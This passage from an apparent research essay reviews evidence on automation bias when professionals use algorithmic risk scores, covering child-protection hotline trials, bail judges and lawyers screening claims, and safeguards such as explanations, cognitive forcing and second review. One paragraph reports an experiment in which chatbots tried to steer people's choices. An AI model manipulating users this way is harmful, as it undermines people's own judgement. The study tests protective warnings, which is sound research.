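Experiments on online workers may not predict how lawyers behave. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examines why some experiments find automation bias and others don't. Of the studies it covers, nine found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Another two tested people with relevant expertise, but on tasks that were not part of their work.

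Three studies in which experts did something close to their real job found much weaker evidence of automation bias, and all four studies that found no evidence of it also had experts doing such work. The survey's groups add up to ten studies that found the bias, not nine, so one may appear twice or in the wrong group. Even so, a large part of the bias in laboratory studies could come from people who have little reason to check the machine's answers.

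This is encouraging for lawyers, who know their field and answer to clients. But Ziadeh and Knoche also found that most studies that found automation bias asked people to predict the future from incomplete information, which is harder than checking a fact about the present. Screening a first phone call requires that kind of prediction. It is also repetitive, and most callers have no claim, so an expert may give each file less attention than she would give a case in an experiment.

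### People with AI against the better of the two

A single experiment can't show whether combining people and AI usually helps. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of results. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

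People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The second figure was −0.27 for tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a lawyer does when she accepts or rejects a case.

People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI to begin with (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

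| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The people who looked at hotel reviews were barely better than guessing, so they had little basis for choosing which of the AI's answers to reject. This fits Grove and Meehl's argument that professionals who predict worse than a formula shouldn't be free to overrule it. By the same reasoning, the argument fails for people who predict better than the formula, because they can gain a lot from seeing its answer.

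Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, and neither did explanations. These results come from comparing different experiments, so they don't rule out a benefit from a well-calibrated score in a particular job. The average loss may also be limited to the earlier studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

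*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger update, used AI agents to search for studies, read them and extract the results. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

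The update leaves out simple predictive models, so it applies more to a language model that screens enquiries than to Fletchers' random forest. It found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, though the researchers warn that other features of those experiments could explain the difference. A law firm could try this by having a model extract dates and check time limits while a lawyer judges the evidence of negligence.

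These averages may not hold for a lawyer who can ring the client. To find out, a firm would have to measure the accuracy of its lawyers alone, of the model alone, and of the lawyers when they can see the score. Fletchers' 91 per cent agreement rate doesn't measure any of these.

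## What happened when professionals screened real cases with a score

No law firm appears to have published a test of screening real cases with a score. The closest evidence from real work comes from child-protection hotlines in the United States, where social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. These agencies receive about four million calls a year and can't visit every family. Staff have a few minutes to decide on each report, using the caller's account and what the agency already knows about the family. If they decide not to investigate, the family often never learns about the report.

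A wrong decision can leave a child in danger. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) calculate that most California children first confirmed as victims between 2014 and 2019 had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Several counties now show staff a risk score, usually from 1 to 20, that ranks children by their predicted chance of entering foster care within two years.

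### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills tested one of these scores in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. The teams could see a score for only about half of the families, chosen at random. A family stayed in the same group throughout the trial, even if somebody reported it again.

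The developers considered random forests and boosted trees, but chose a regularised logistic regression to save computing time. Their version, called LASSO, adds a penalty to the log loss during training:

*λ* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … )

where the *w*s are the model's weights and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A feature keeps a weight only if it improves the predictions by more than the weight costs, so many weights end up at exactly zero. The developers gave the model several hundred features. Most of its predictive power came from the household's past contact with child protection, and it didn't use the new allegation at all.

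The 1 to 20 scale is a ranking, not a percentage. At a score of 15, the predicted chance of foster care was 14 per cent, although the score might sound like a 75 per cent risk. At 20, the predicted chance was 48 per cent. The screen also showed the percentage in a corner, but the teams seem to have talked only about the ranking.

Nobody had to consult the score. The teams recorded it in their notes in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it, and may have looked at it in others.

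Grimon and Mills then matched the children to hospital records from the whole state, which gave them outcomes for the rejected cases too, including children the agency had never visited. Injury admissions were 21 per cent lower in the group with scores, at about 13 per hundred children instead of 17. The *p*-value was 0.068, so if the scores had no effect, about 7 in 100 such trials would still produce a difference at least this large. The reduction was 29 per cent in an earlier version of the paper, Grimon and Mills (2025).

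The main measure of harm combined six kinds of hospital visit that can signal maltreatment. It fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a *p*-value of 0.046. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not how to combine them. The trial found no clear effect on foster-care placements or on new reports about the same children, though it was too small to detect a moderate change in placements.

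For 11 per cent of the children in the group with scores, the team tried to open the score but found it temporarily unavailable. Those children did no better than the group without scores, which supports the main result.

### How a score can help people who don't follow it

The teams investigated about 30 per cent of cases whether or not they saw a score. More surprisingly, they investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, and seeing the score hardly changed this.

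Screeners have good reasons not to follow such a score closely. A child who scores 20 may already have a social worker, and the agency had investigated 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another visit might add little. A child with no history gets a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly describes sexual abuse.

The teams still chose better when they had the score. Random assignment gave both groups the same average risk at the start. Among the children the teams turned away, those in the group with scores later suffered 0.06 standard deviations less harm, though this result is also only marginally significant. Since the agency had not investigated either set of children after that first report, the teams had probably become better at recognising who was safe. Investigators found injuries in about 11 per cent of the children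 they investigated in the group with scores, and 6 per cent in the other group. They did not normally see the scores.

The meeting notes give some idea of why. Teams with a score were about four percentage points more likely to mention the other children in the family or who had custody. They were also about four points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", which suggests they were comparing the allegation with the family's past. Almost all the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those whose notes contained a question mark or the word "unclear". Grimon and Mills think the score spared teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for the new allegation. But they can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded people to consider the history.

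Grimon and Mills also asked whether the agency should simply have investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. State law didn't allow them to test this, so they estimated some outcomes, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Even with those assumptions, the teams with a score did about as well as the algorithm alone. They conclude that people and algorithm together would outperform automation. The difference in children's health was not statistically significant, so the evidence on that outcome supports a weaker claim.

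### Teams that explained the score away

Douglas County, also in Colorado, introduced a similar score and let researchers record its meetings. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts covering 207 reports, some of which went to teams with access to the score. The teams averaged 12 minutes per report.

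When the score matched the team's view, the members said so and moved on. They mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one person called a 12 "a very neutral number". When the score conflicted with their view, they looked for reasons why it might be wrong. They said that it gave too much weight to old events, or that it couldn't reflect a recent divorce or a parent who had stopped taking medication. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, both times towards more action.

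Some of these explanations were sound, because the model didn't use the current report. But the caseworkers never criticised scores that agreed with them, even though those scores left out the same information. Questioning only the scores they disagreed with was a poor way to find out when the model was wrong. The quiz players were similarly reluctant to abandon a wrong answer once one AI had repeated it.

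Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistical association between the scores and the teams' decisions. The score may still have been useful, because the Colorado trial found almost the same thing and still had fewer injuries. The timing of the score may matter more. Douglas County told its teams to look at the score after discussing the report and reaching an initial view. In the trial, somebody read out the score before the team deliberated, so it could influence their discussion. No study has directly compared the two procedures in these counties, and the Douglas County recordings date from soon after the tool's introduction, when many staff didn't know how it worked.

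Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a much larger set of records, about 130,000 observations from a county in the western United States. From December 2021, because of a technical limitation, teams could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They conclude that the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk reports, had no clear effect on high-risk ones, and lost its influence over time even though teams consulted it more often.

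This evidence is weaker than the number of records suggests. The main estimates use only 6,845 observations. Because the timestamps were unreliable, the researchers couldn't separate morning from afternoon meetings held before the tool was introduced, so they couldn't check whether morning and afternoon teams already made different decisions. Afterwards, morning teams investigated 48 per cent of reports and afternoon teams 37 per cent, but they also received somewhat different kinds of report. The paper also describes the effect on low-risk reports as an increase in one place and a decrease in others. Vaithianathan led the development of the tool used in the Colorado trial, so she had no obvious reason to play down the benefits of such scores.

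The same county coloured its scores from green to red. Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just below and just above each change of colour, where the model's predictions were nearly identical. Teams investigated reports just inside red more often than those just below it, in orange. Most of the other boundaries made no difference, and the one between "very low" and "low" risk had the opposite of the expected effect.

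Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found clearer evidence that a label can matter in addition to the prediction behind it. Bail judges received explicit recommendations in only some cases, and a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40 per cent in marginal cases. A law firm with a cut-off of 30 per cent might see a similar effect. The bus driver's lawyer would learn almost nothing from the difference between scores of 29 and 31 per cent, but the labels "reject" and "continue" could lead her to opposite decisions.

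### Supervisors who acted on the highest scores

In a more recent trial, staff did respond to the score itself. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County in the United States. The score went to supervisors deciding which investigations needed closer scrutiny. When they had a score, they arranged more foster-care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, but little changed for children at lower risk.

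Baron and colleagues also found fewer later reports of maltreatment. This is encouraging but less direct evidence of safety than hospital records. Some reports might stop only because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that people were reporting. Grimon and Mills consider new reports a noisy measure because they depend on who happens to see the child.

None of these trials confirmed the common fear that a score would widen racial gaps. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that it did. In the Colorado trial, teams without a score investigated Black children with below-average scores far more often than other children with similar scores, and this gap almost disappeared when teams could see the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had just over 20 children.

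Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, examined the same question in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary of an earlier version of the paper, the county's tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children in investigations, case openings and removals from home. A law firm couldn't assume that a score would do the same for its own callers, but it could measure whether its lawyers treat similar claims more equally with or without one.

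### When the screen showed the wrong score

Allegheny County introduced its tool in August 2016 and later discovered that the database had been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs. A family with a long history could therefore look as if it had none. The county disclosed the fault, which gave researchers a natural experiment that would have been unethical to run deliberately.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated each score from corrected records and compared it with the score staff had seen at the time. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. Where they were wrong, the researchers could see whether staff had followed the displayed score or made a decision that fitted the correct one better.

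The tool labelled a report as a "mandatory" investigation if a child's predicted risk of foster care was 18 or higher on the 20-point scale. Staff could still turn the report away with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports with this label, but only 57 per cent of those labelled because of the fault.

A fall of nine points is modest, and staff still investigated most of the wrongly labelled reports. Investigating them may often have been reasonable, since a child whose correct score was 17 would also be at high risk. The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low.

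| Reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | Share that staff investigated | Share of those families that then received services |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed score too low | almost 60% | more than 50% |
| Displayed score correct or too high | about 30% | 15% |

Staff investigated families whose risk was underestimated about twice as often as the other group, and the visits usually confirmed that those families needed help. If staff had relied only on the scores they saw, they would have investigated both groups equally often. When a report should have had the "mandatory" label, staff were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of foster care was more than 12 points too low.

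The staff didn't need to know about the fault to do this. They had heard the call, could open the records the model should have used, and had done the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who had always worked with a score would do as well.

The comparison could make the staff look somewhat more perceptive than they were. The researchers recalculated the scores from records that had sometimes changed since the call, for example because the agency had identified a different adult as the person responsible. A "correct" score could therefore include information that emerged only after staff decided to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the false zeros.

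Staff also took the tool into account. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 per cent of the reports it would have labelled "mandatory". Afterwards, they investigated 71 per cent of the reports with that label, although the overall rate of investigation stayed at about 45 per cent. The agency accepted 21 per cent of investigated families for services, up from 18 per cent.

The county later found a problem with one of the labels used to train the model. At first, the tool predicted both foster care and another call to the hotline, and displayed the higher of the two scores. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a summary by the county's Department of Human Services, explains that later versions dropped the prediction of another call because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, such as a parent in a custody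 dispute calling repeatedly. Staff could not have corrected this by checking the inputs, because the model was accurately predicting calls rather than serious abuse or neglect.

### Bail judges who did worse than the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges could disagree, and did so in 18 per cent of cases. They released 54 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and detained 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing.

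To assess these overrides, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more of them arrested again, even if she chooses well. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores.

Some of those low-scoring defendants had stayed in jail, so nobody knew whether they would have missed a hearing or been arrested again. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, which let the researchers estimate how often this would have happened. Suppose one judge releases 90 per cent of the low-scoring group, and 14 per cent of those released get into trouble. Another releases 95 per cent, and 15 per cent get into trouble. If the trend continues, the figure for releasing everyone in the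 group would be 16 per cent. This method goes further than contraction, which compares lenient and strict decision-makers, because it extends the trend beyond the most lenient judge. The estimate is only as good as that extension, though Angelova and colleagues got similar answers when they extended the trend in several different ways.

If 18.4 per cent of the defendants a judge released got into trouble, compared with 16 per cent under the algorithm at the same release rate, her choices would have added 2.4 percentage points. That was the average gap in the real data, or about 24 more defendants in trouble for every 1,000 released. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than random selection.

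Ten per cent of the judges did better than the algorithm. They disagreed with it about as often as their colleagues did, and about similar defendants, but they differed in how they used facts that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

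A court can't easily act on this by letting only the good judges override the score, because even about 600 cases per judge, the average here, were too few to measure most judges reliably. A law firm deciding which of its lawyers could override the score would have the same problem, and would also have to wait years for the claims to finish.

The working conditions probably made the judges' decisions worse. Judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that contained the scores and the recommendation. The hearing generally lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link, and the judge typically asked no questions. The report included facts that the algorithm left out, such as the defendant's address and a pretrial officer's concerns, but the judge had little chance to find out what they meant.

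These results are compatible with the Colorado trial because the two studies made different comparisons. Grimon and Mills mainly compared people who had a score with people who had none, while Angelova and colleagues compared people who had a score with the score alone. Judges could make better decisions with a score than without one and still do worse than if they had always followed it. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled laboratory experiments.

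The bail study also had an unusually clear standard, because the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. The researchers could therefore count a bad prediction as a bad decision. A lawyer, by contrast, might knowingly accept a claim with a 35 per cent chance of success because the client has been badly hurt and has nowhere else to go. A similar study of law firms would count that decision as a mistake if the claim failed.

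### A category that was hard to change

Overrides can also be rare because the rules discourage them. Poland used a computer-based interview to divide unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. An article published by the Berlin research institute HIIG gives the shares as 2, 65 and 33 per cent. For one question, people had to choose their main obstacle to finding work from 22 fixed answers. People in the third profile were less likely to get help. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* notes that single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be placed in it.

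HIIG's article says that the rules made a profile difficult to change. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal criticised the lack of any legal framework for unemployed people to request a different one. The only rule it found let a job centre set a new profile if the person's situation changed after the help had begun, so it did not cover people whose profile was wrong from the start.

The staff were not necessarily convinced by the system. AlgorithmWatch cites a government evaluation in which 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. The government later decided to scrap it. In such a system, a clerk can think a category is wrong and still have no practical way to change it, which leaves the person who needs help with the same result as if the clerk had trusted the category. A low rate of overrides would therefore be weak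 evidence of automation bias.

A law firm can have this problem without any formal rule. If a lawyer has to write a memo and get a partner to sign it whenever she keeps a low-scoring case, she may reject some of these cases even when she disagrees with the score.

### Which of these conditions a law firm shares

Fletchers' lawyers work in conditions that partly resemble each of the American settings.

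| Setting | Who decides | Information outside the score | Freedom to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado trial | a team of about five | the new allegation | full |
| Douglas County | a small team | the new allegation and parents' court records | full |
| Allegheny County | a call worker | the call and the correct records | supervisor's approval needed in some high-risk cases |
| Bail court | one judge | the charges, address and officer's concerns | full |
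| Fletchers | a lawyer, with an overturn team for rejections | often little until somebody contacts the client | full, according to the firm |

Both the Colorado teams and the bail judges were free to disagree with the score, so that freedom can't explain the results by itself. A shortage of time can't either, because the Colorado teams finished about three-quarters of their discussions in under 15 minutes. Team discussion may have helped, as Grimon and Mills suggest, but they found no clear difference in children's health between larger and smaller teams, and the teams in Douglas County seldom changed their minds. Most lawyers presumably read an enquiry alone. It isn't clear from public accounts whether the members of Fletchers' overturn team discuss each file or divide the files between them.

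The kind of information people had seems more important. The Colorado teams knew what the caller had just reported, which was essential information that the model did not use. They also knew that the model did not use it, so it was clear that their job was to judge the present while the model summarised the past. In Allegheny County, staff could check the facts behind a score themselves.

A law firm's score usually comes from the same enquiry that the lawyer reads, so until she contacts the client, her position is closer to that of the bail judge with his written report than to that of the Colorado teams.

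The firm's commercial interest is another difference. A child-protection agency that misses a serious case may face a public scandal, and Haim and Vaithianathan note that this could lead agencies to investigate too much. In the two Douglas County cases where the score changed the decision, the team was already cautious and the score made it more so. At a law firm, a low score supports declining a case, which the firm's finances already favour, so its staff may have less reason to question the score than a social worker would. Nobody seems to have tested this in a law firm.

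Grimon and Mills could also follow the children whom the agency turned away, because hospitals still recorded their injuries. A law firm has no comparable record of the callers it rejects. It could still copy the trial's random assignment by hiding the score for a random half of its enquiries. At two thousand enquiries a month, it would take less than three months to have as many cases as there were children in the Colorado trial, and the firm would soon know whether the score changed which cases its lawyers accepted. To learn whether those changes were improvements, it would have to contact or investigate a sample of the people it rejected, both with and without the score.

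## Which safeguards reduce over-reliance

Hiding the score on a random half of enquiries can show a firm that its lawyers follow wrong scores, but it doesn't stop them from doing so. If the firm stopped showing scores altogether, it would lose whatever help they give. Most safeguards try to keep that help while making people more likely to notice a mistake. The evidence for these safeguards comes mainly from people with no stake in the answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people could tell good advice from bad, and 20 of them used novices.

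### Explanations

One safeguard is to show the model's reasons next to the score. If a lawyer sees that a case's 12 per cent score depends mostly on a wrong date, she can discard the score.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer it explains. They asked 27 master's students to solve puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a visual pattern. The students answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer each time.

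The students' accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their average confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. The explanations made the students more confident without making them more accurate, though the sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

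An explanation can also describe the model's general faults. In Daish, Dix and colleagues' *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people without relevant expertise decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose details came from American court data. In one condition they saw only an AI's recommendation, and in another they also saw a chart of how biased the AI supposedly was against Black or white candidates. They agreed with the AI 58.9 per cent of the time without the chart and 56.6 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.305). Their average rating of the system's usability fell from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100 with the chart.

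Several measures of bias improved. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates was 26.6 percentage points without AI, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with both recommendations and charts. But participants made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Unbiased people with the same 60 per cent accuracy as these participants would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. This suggests that the unequal numbers of decisions could account for most of the improvement, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation beforehand that they would not distort the results.

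Defenders of explanations reply that people use them when they make an answer easy to check. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, accepting the answer is easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem.

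Another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments fits this reply. They gave 80 students logic questions from the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. Students who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5 per cent of the questions right, while those who also read its explanations got 72.5 per cent right. A written argument is easier to compare with a written question than with a picture. But the experiments also used different AI models, so the form of the task may not fully explain the difference in results. Even with explanations, the students corrected only 47.5 per cent of the AI's errors.

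A lawyer could check "low because the accident was more than three years ago" in seconds, but to check "low because similar cases were declined" she would have to read those cases. Neither explanation would include the radiologist's note in the joiner's case, because the model never had it. Explanations are most promising for catching mistakes in the information on the form, and of little use for facts that nobody entered.

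### Deciding before seeing the score

A number seen early can become an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust their later judgements too little. The lawyer could avoid this by recording her own decision before the score appears. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs like this, which make people think before they accept advice.

In an early test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly for three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

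| Pictures on which the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Any of the three forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The three forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people with no AI still did much better on these pictures. The designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a 30-second wait.

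With forcing, people rejected more of the AI's bad advice but also some of its good advice, so they found the right ingredient in 57 per cent of all the pictures, compared with 56 per cent without forcing. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the pictures, so these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right.

A law firm would face the same trade-off, but in different proportions. Suppose a model recommends 1,000 rejections, of which 90 are wrong. If forcing had the same effects as in the meal experiment, lawyers would correct about 17 more wrongful rejections but needlessly keep about 45 more hopeless cases. Overall accuracy would fall, but forcing would still be worthwhile if losing a good claim did more harm than about three unnecessary investigations. Meal pictures are a poor basis for estimating a firm's real numbers, but the calculation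 shows why a firm shouldn't judge this safeguard by overall accuracy.

Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Buçinca said that participants disliked the interventions, and another researcher, Riva, suggested that legal and medical professionals may tolerate more friction than consumers. The benefits in the meal experiment also went mostly to people who said they enjoyed demanding thought, so a firm that tested the design on its keenest lawyers might get a misleading result.

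Later experiments give some support to having people decide before they see the AI's assessment. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people in Spain to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements. In the first of two experiments, 150 people each judged three cases, and the AI's assessment of the third contradicted the evidence. People judged that case less accurately when they saw the wrong assessment before giving their own judgement. Agudo and colleagues also cite an experiment on bail decisions in which people were most accurate if they made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's.

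Committing to an answer doesn't seem to stop professionals from changing their minds. In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 420 primary care doctors assessed a written case and then saw an AI's recommendation. They were more likely to change their decision when the AI disagreed with them. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made their own diagnoses first. After seeing the AI's diagnoses, they corrected between 35 and 47 per cent of their mistakes but also abandoned some correct diagnoses. Other specialists who used the AI from the start also improved, so deciding first was not necessary to benefit from it.

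Deciding first can also encourage people to use the score only as confirmation. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) reports that psychologists trusted AI triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when they matched the psychologists' own judgement. The Douglas County teams, which also decided first, behaved similarly.

Cognitive forcing, which tries to make people think harder, has sometimes failed. *AI Watchdog* mentions a 2026 trial by Vejandla and colleagues, with 373 participants, in which forcing did not protect people from a biased AI's advice about mental health emergencies. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse. It also mentions doctors who grew tired of alerts.

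*AI Watchdog* also reports its own experiment, in which 150 people talked to chatbots that tried to steer their choices. Participants followed the steering 71.7 per cent of the time without help and 53.7 per cent of the time with a short, well-timed warning. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed it 63.0 per cent of the time, which was not clearly different from either of the other results. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment doesn't show that writing a reply makes the warning less effective, but a firm shouldn't assume that a compulsory "reasons" box will make its lawyers more careful.

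If a law firm's lawyers must read and decide on every enquiry before they see its score, the score no longer saves them any reading. Deciding first therefore suits cases that a lawyer is going to read anyway, including those near the cut-off and those that go to a second reviewer.

### Changing what the screen shows

A firm could write "lawyers accepted 12 of every 100 past cases like this" instead of "12%". This wording makes clear that the number describes the case's chances, not the model's certainty, and reminds the lawyer that some similar cases were good. Zhang and colleagues used similar wording and found no clear gain in accuracy, but they did not compare it with a percentage, so their experiment can't show which is better.

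Bands such as "low", "medium" and "high" avoid a false impression of precision, since a lawyer has little use for the difference between 11 and 12 per cent. However, they make small differences in score matter near the boundaries, as the red band did in the county that coloured its child-protection scores.

A set of possible answers, as in conformal prediction, adds little when the only options are to accept or decline, because a set containing both is equivalent to abstaining. Sets are more informative when there are many options, such as when deciding which team should take a case.

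The firm could also hide the score on cases that the model handles badly. In an experiment on the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues tested a rule that used the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities were far apart and the student's answer otherwise. The rule would have been right 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for students who saw the AI's probabilities. This comparison may overstate the rule's benefit, because the researchers devised the rule afterwards and applied it to the same students' answers. The rule also fails when the model gives a wrong answer a high probability, as it might for the surgical robot.

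Replacing a recommendation with a plain description may do more to protect people's judgement. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts, who chose between medical and police help for people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their choices were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same kind of AI only attached a descriptive flag, their decisions stayed unbiased. A law firm could show "no record of a second X-ray" instead of "reject".

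Leaving out the recommendation might also remove some of the benefit. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) compared three kinds of support for decisions in medical emergencies: none, an AI summary of the information, and the summary with a recommendation. Accuracy differed across the three, but the summary alone was neither significantly better than no support nor significantly worse than the summary with a recommendation, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the recommendation helped.

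General warnings have also had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified items with a biased AI's help. In two, those who knew the AI's error rate or had read a general warning followed its mistakes less. In the third, the warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while the AI was helping, but it made them less likely to repeat its errors later when working alone.

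### Matching the score to the lawyer's own confidence

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, argue that calibration alone is not enough, because the score should also fit the user's own judgement. Let *h* be a lawyer's confidence that a case is good before she sees the score, and *b* the score. The two are aligned if, whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′,

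P(good | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(good | *h*′, *b*′)

If the lawyer and the model both rate one case at least as highly as another, the first case must be at least as likely to be good. A calibrated score can fail this test. Suppose the lawyer finds half the cases at each score promising.

| Score | Good, among cases she finds promising | Good, among cases she doubts | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 10% | 40% |
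| 60% | 50% | 70% | 60% |

Each score is right on average, but among the cases a decision-maker finds promising, those with higher scores are less likely to be good. If she trusts higher scores more, she will sometimes choose the wrong cases.

With perfect alignment, the decision-maker's best policy is to continue with a case if its score is above a cut-off that depends only on how confident she already was. For instance, she might continue with a promising case if it scores above 10 per cent, but with a doubtful one only if it scores above 40 per cent. With four levels of confidence and ten possible scores from the screen, she has to learn four cut-offs instead of the right decision for each of 40 combinations.

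The theory measures regret, which is the total value a learner loses compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. Without alignment, regret over *T* cases can grow at least as fast as √(|*H*| × |*B*| × *T*), where |*H*| and |*B*| are the numbers of confidence levels for the person and the model. With perfect alignment, a simple learning algorithm can keep regret within a constant multiple of √(|*H*| × *T* × log *T*). This bound does not depend on |*B*|, the number of scores the model can give.

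Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this on data from two earlier studies of people given AI advice. On every task except guessing people's incomes from census data, algorithms that assumed alignment learned faster than one that didn't, even though the alignment was imperfect. The learners were programs rather than people, and they saw the correct answer after every case. Lawyers don't get that feedback for the callers they turn away, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave this harder problem for later work.

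### What the overturn team's agreement can mean

Fletchers relies mainly on second review, in which its overturn team checks the cases that SIDSS rejects. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions and cognitive forcing among the safeguards that have helped people rely on AI appropriately. But a second opinion is of little use unless it is independent of the first.

Dan Taylor told Legal Futures that the team agreed with SIDSS in an "overwhelming number of cases". Suppose this means 97 per cent. The table shows two ways to reach that figure for 1,000 rejections, assuming the team never overturns a correct one.

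| | Wrongful rejections | Overturned | Left in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, careful reviewers | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Less accurate tool, reviewers swayed by the rejection | 90 | 30 | 60 |

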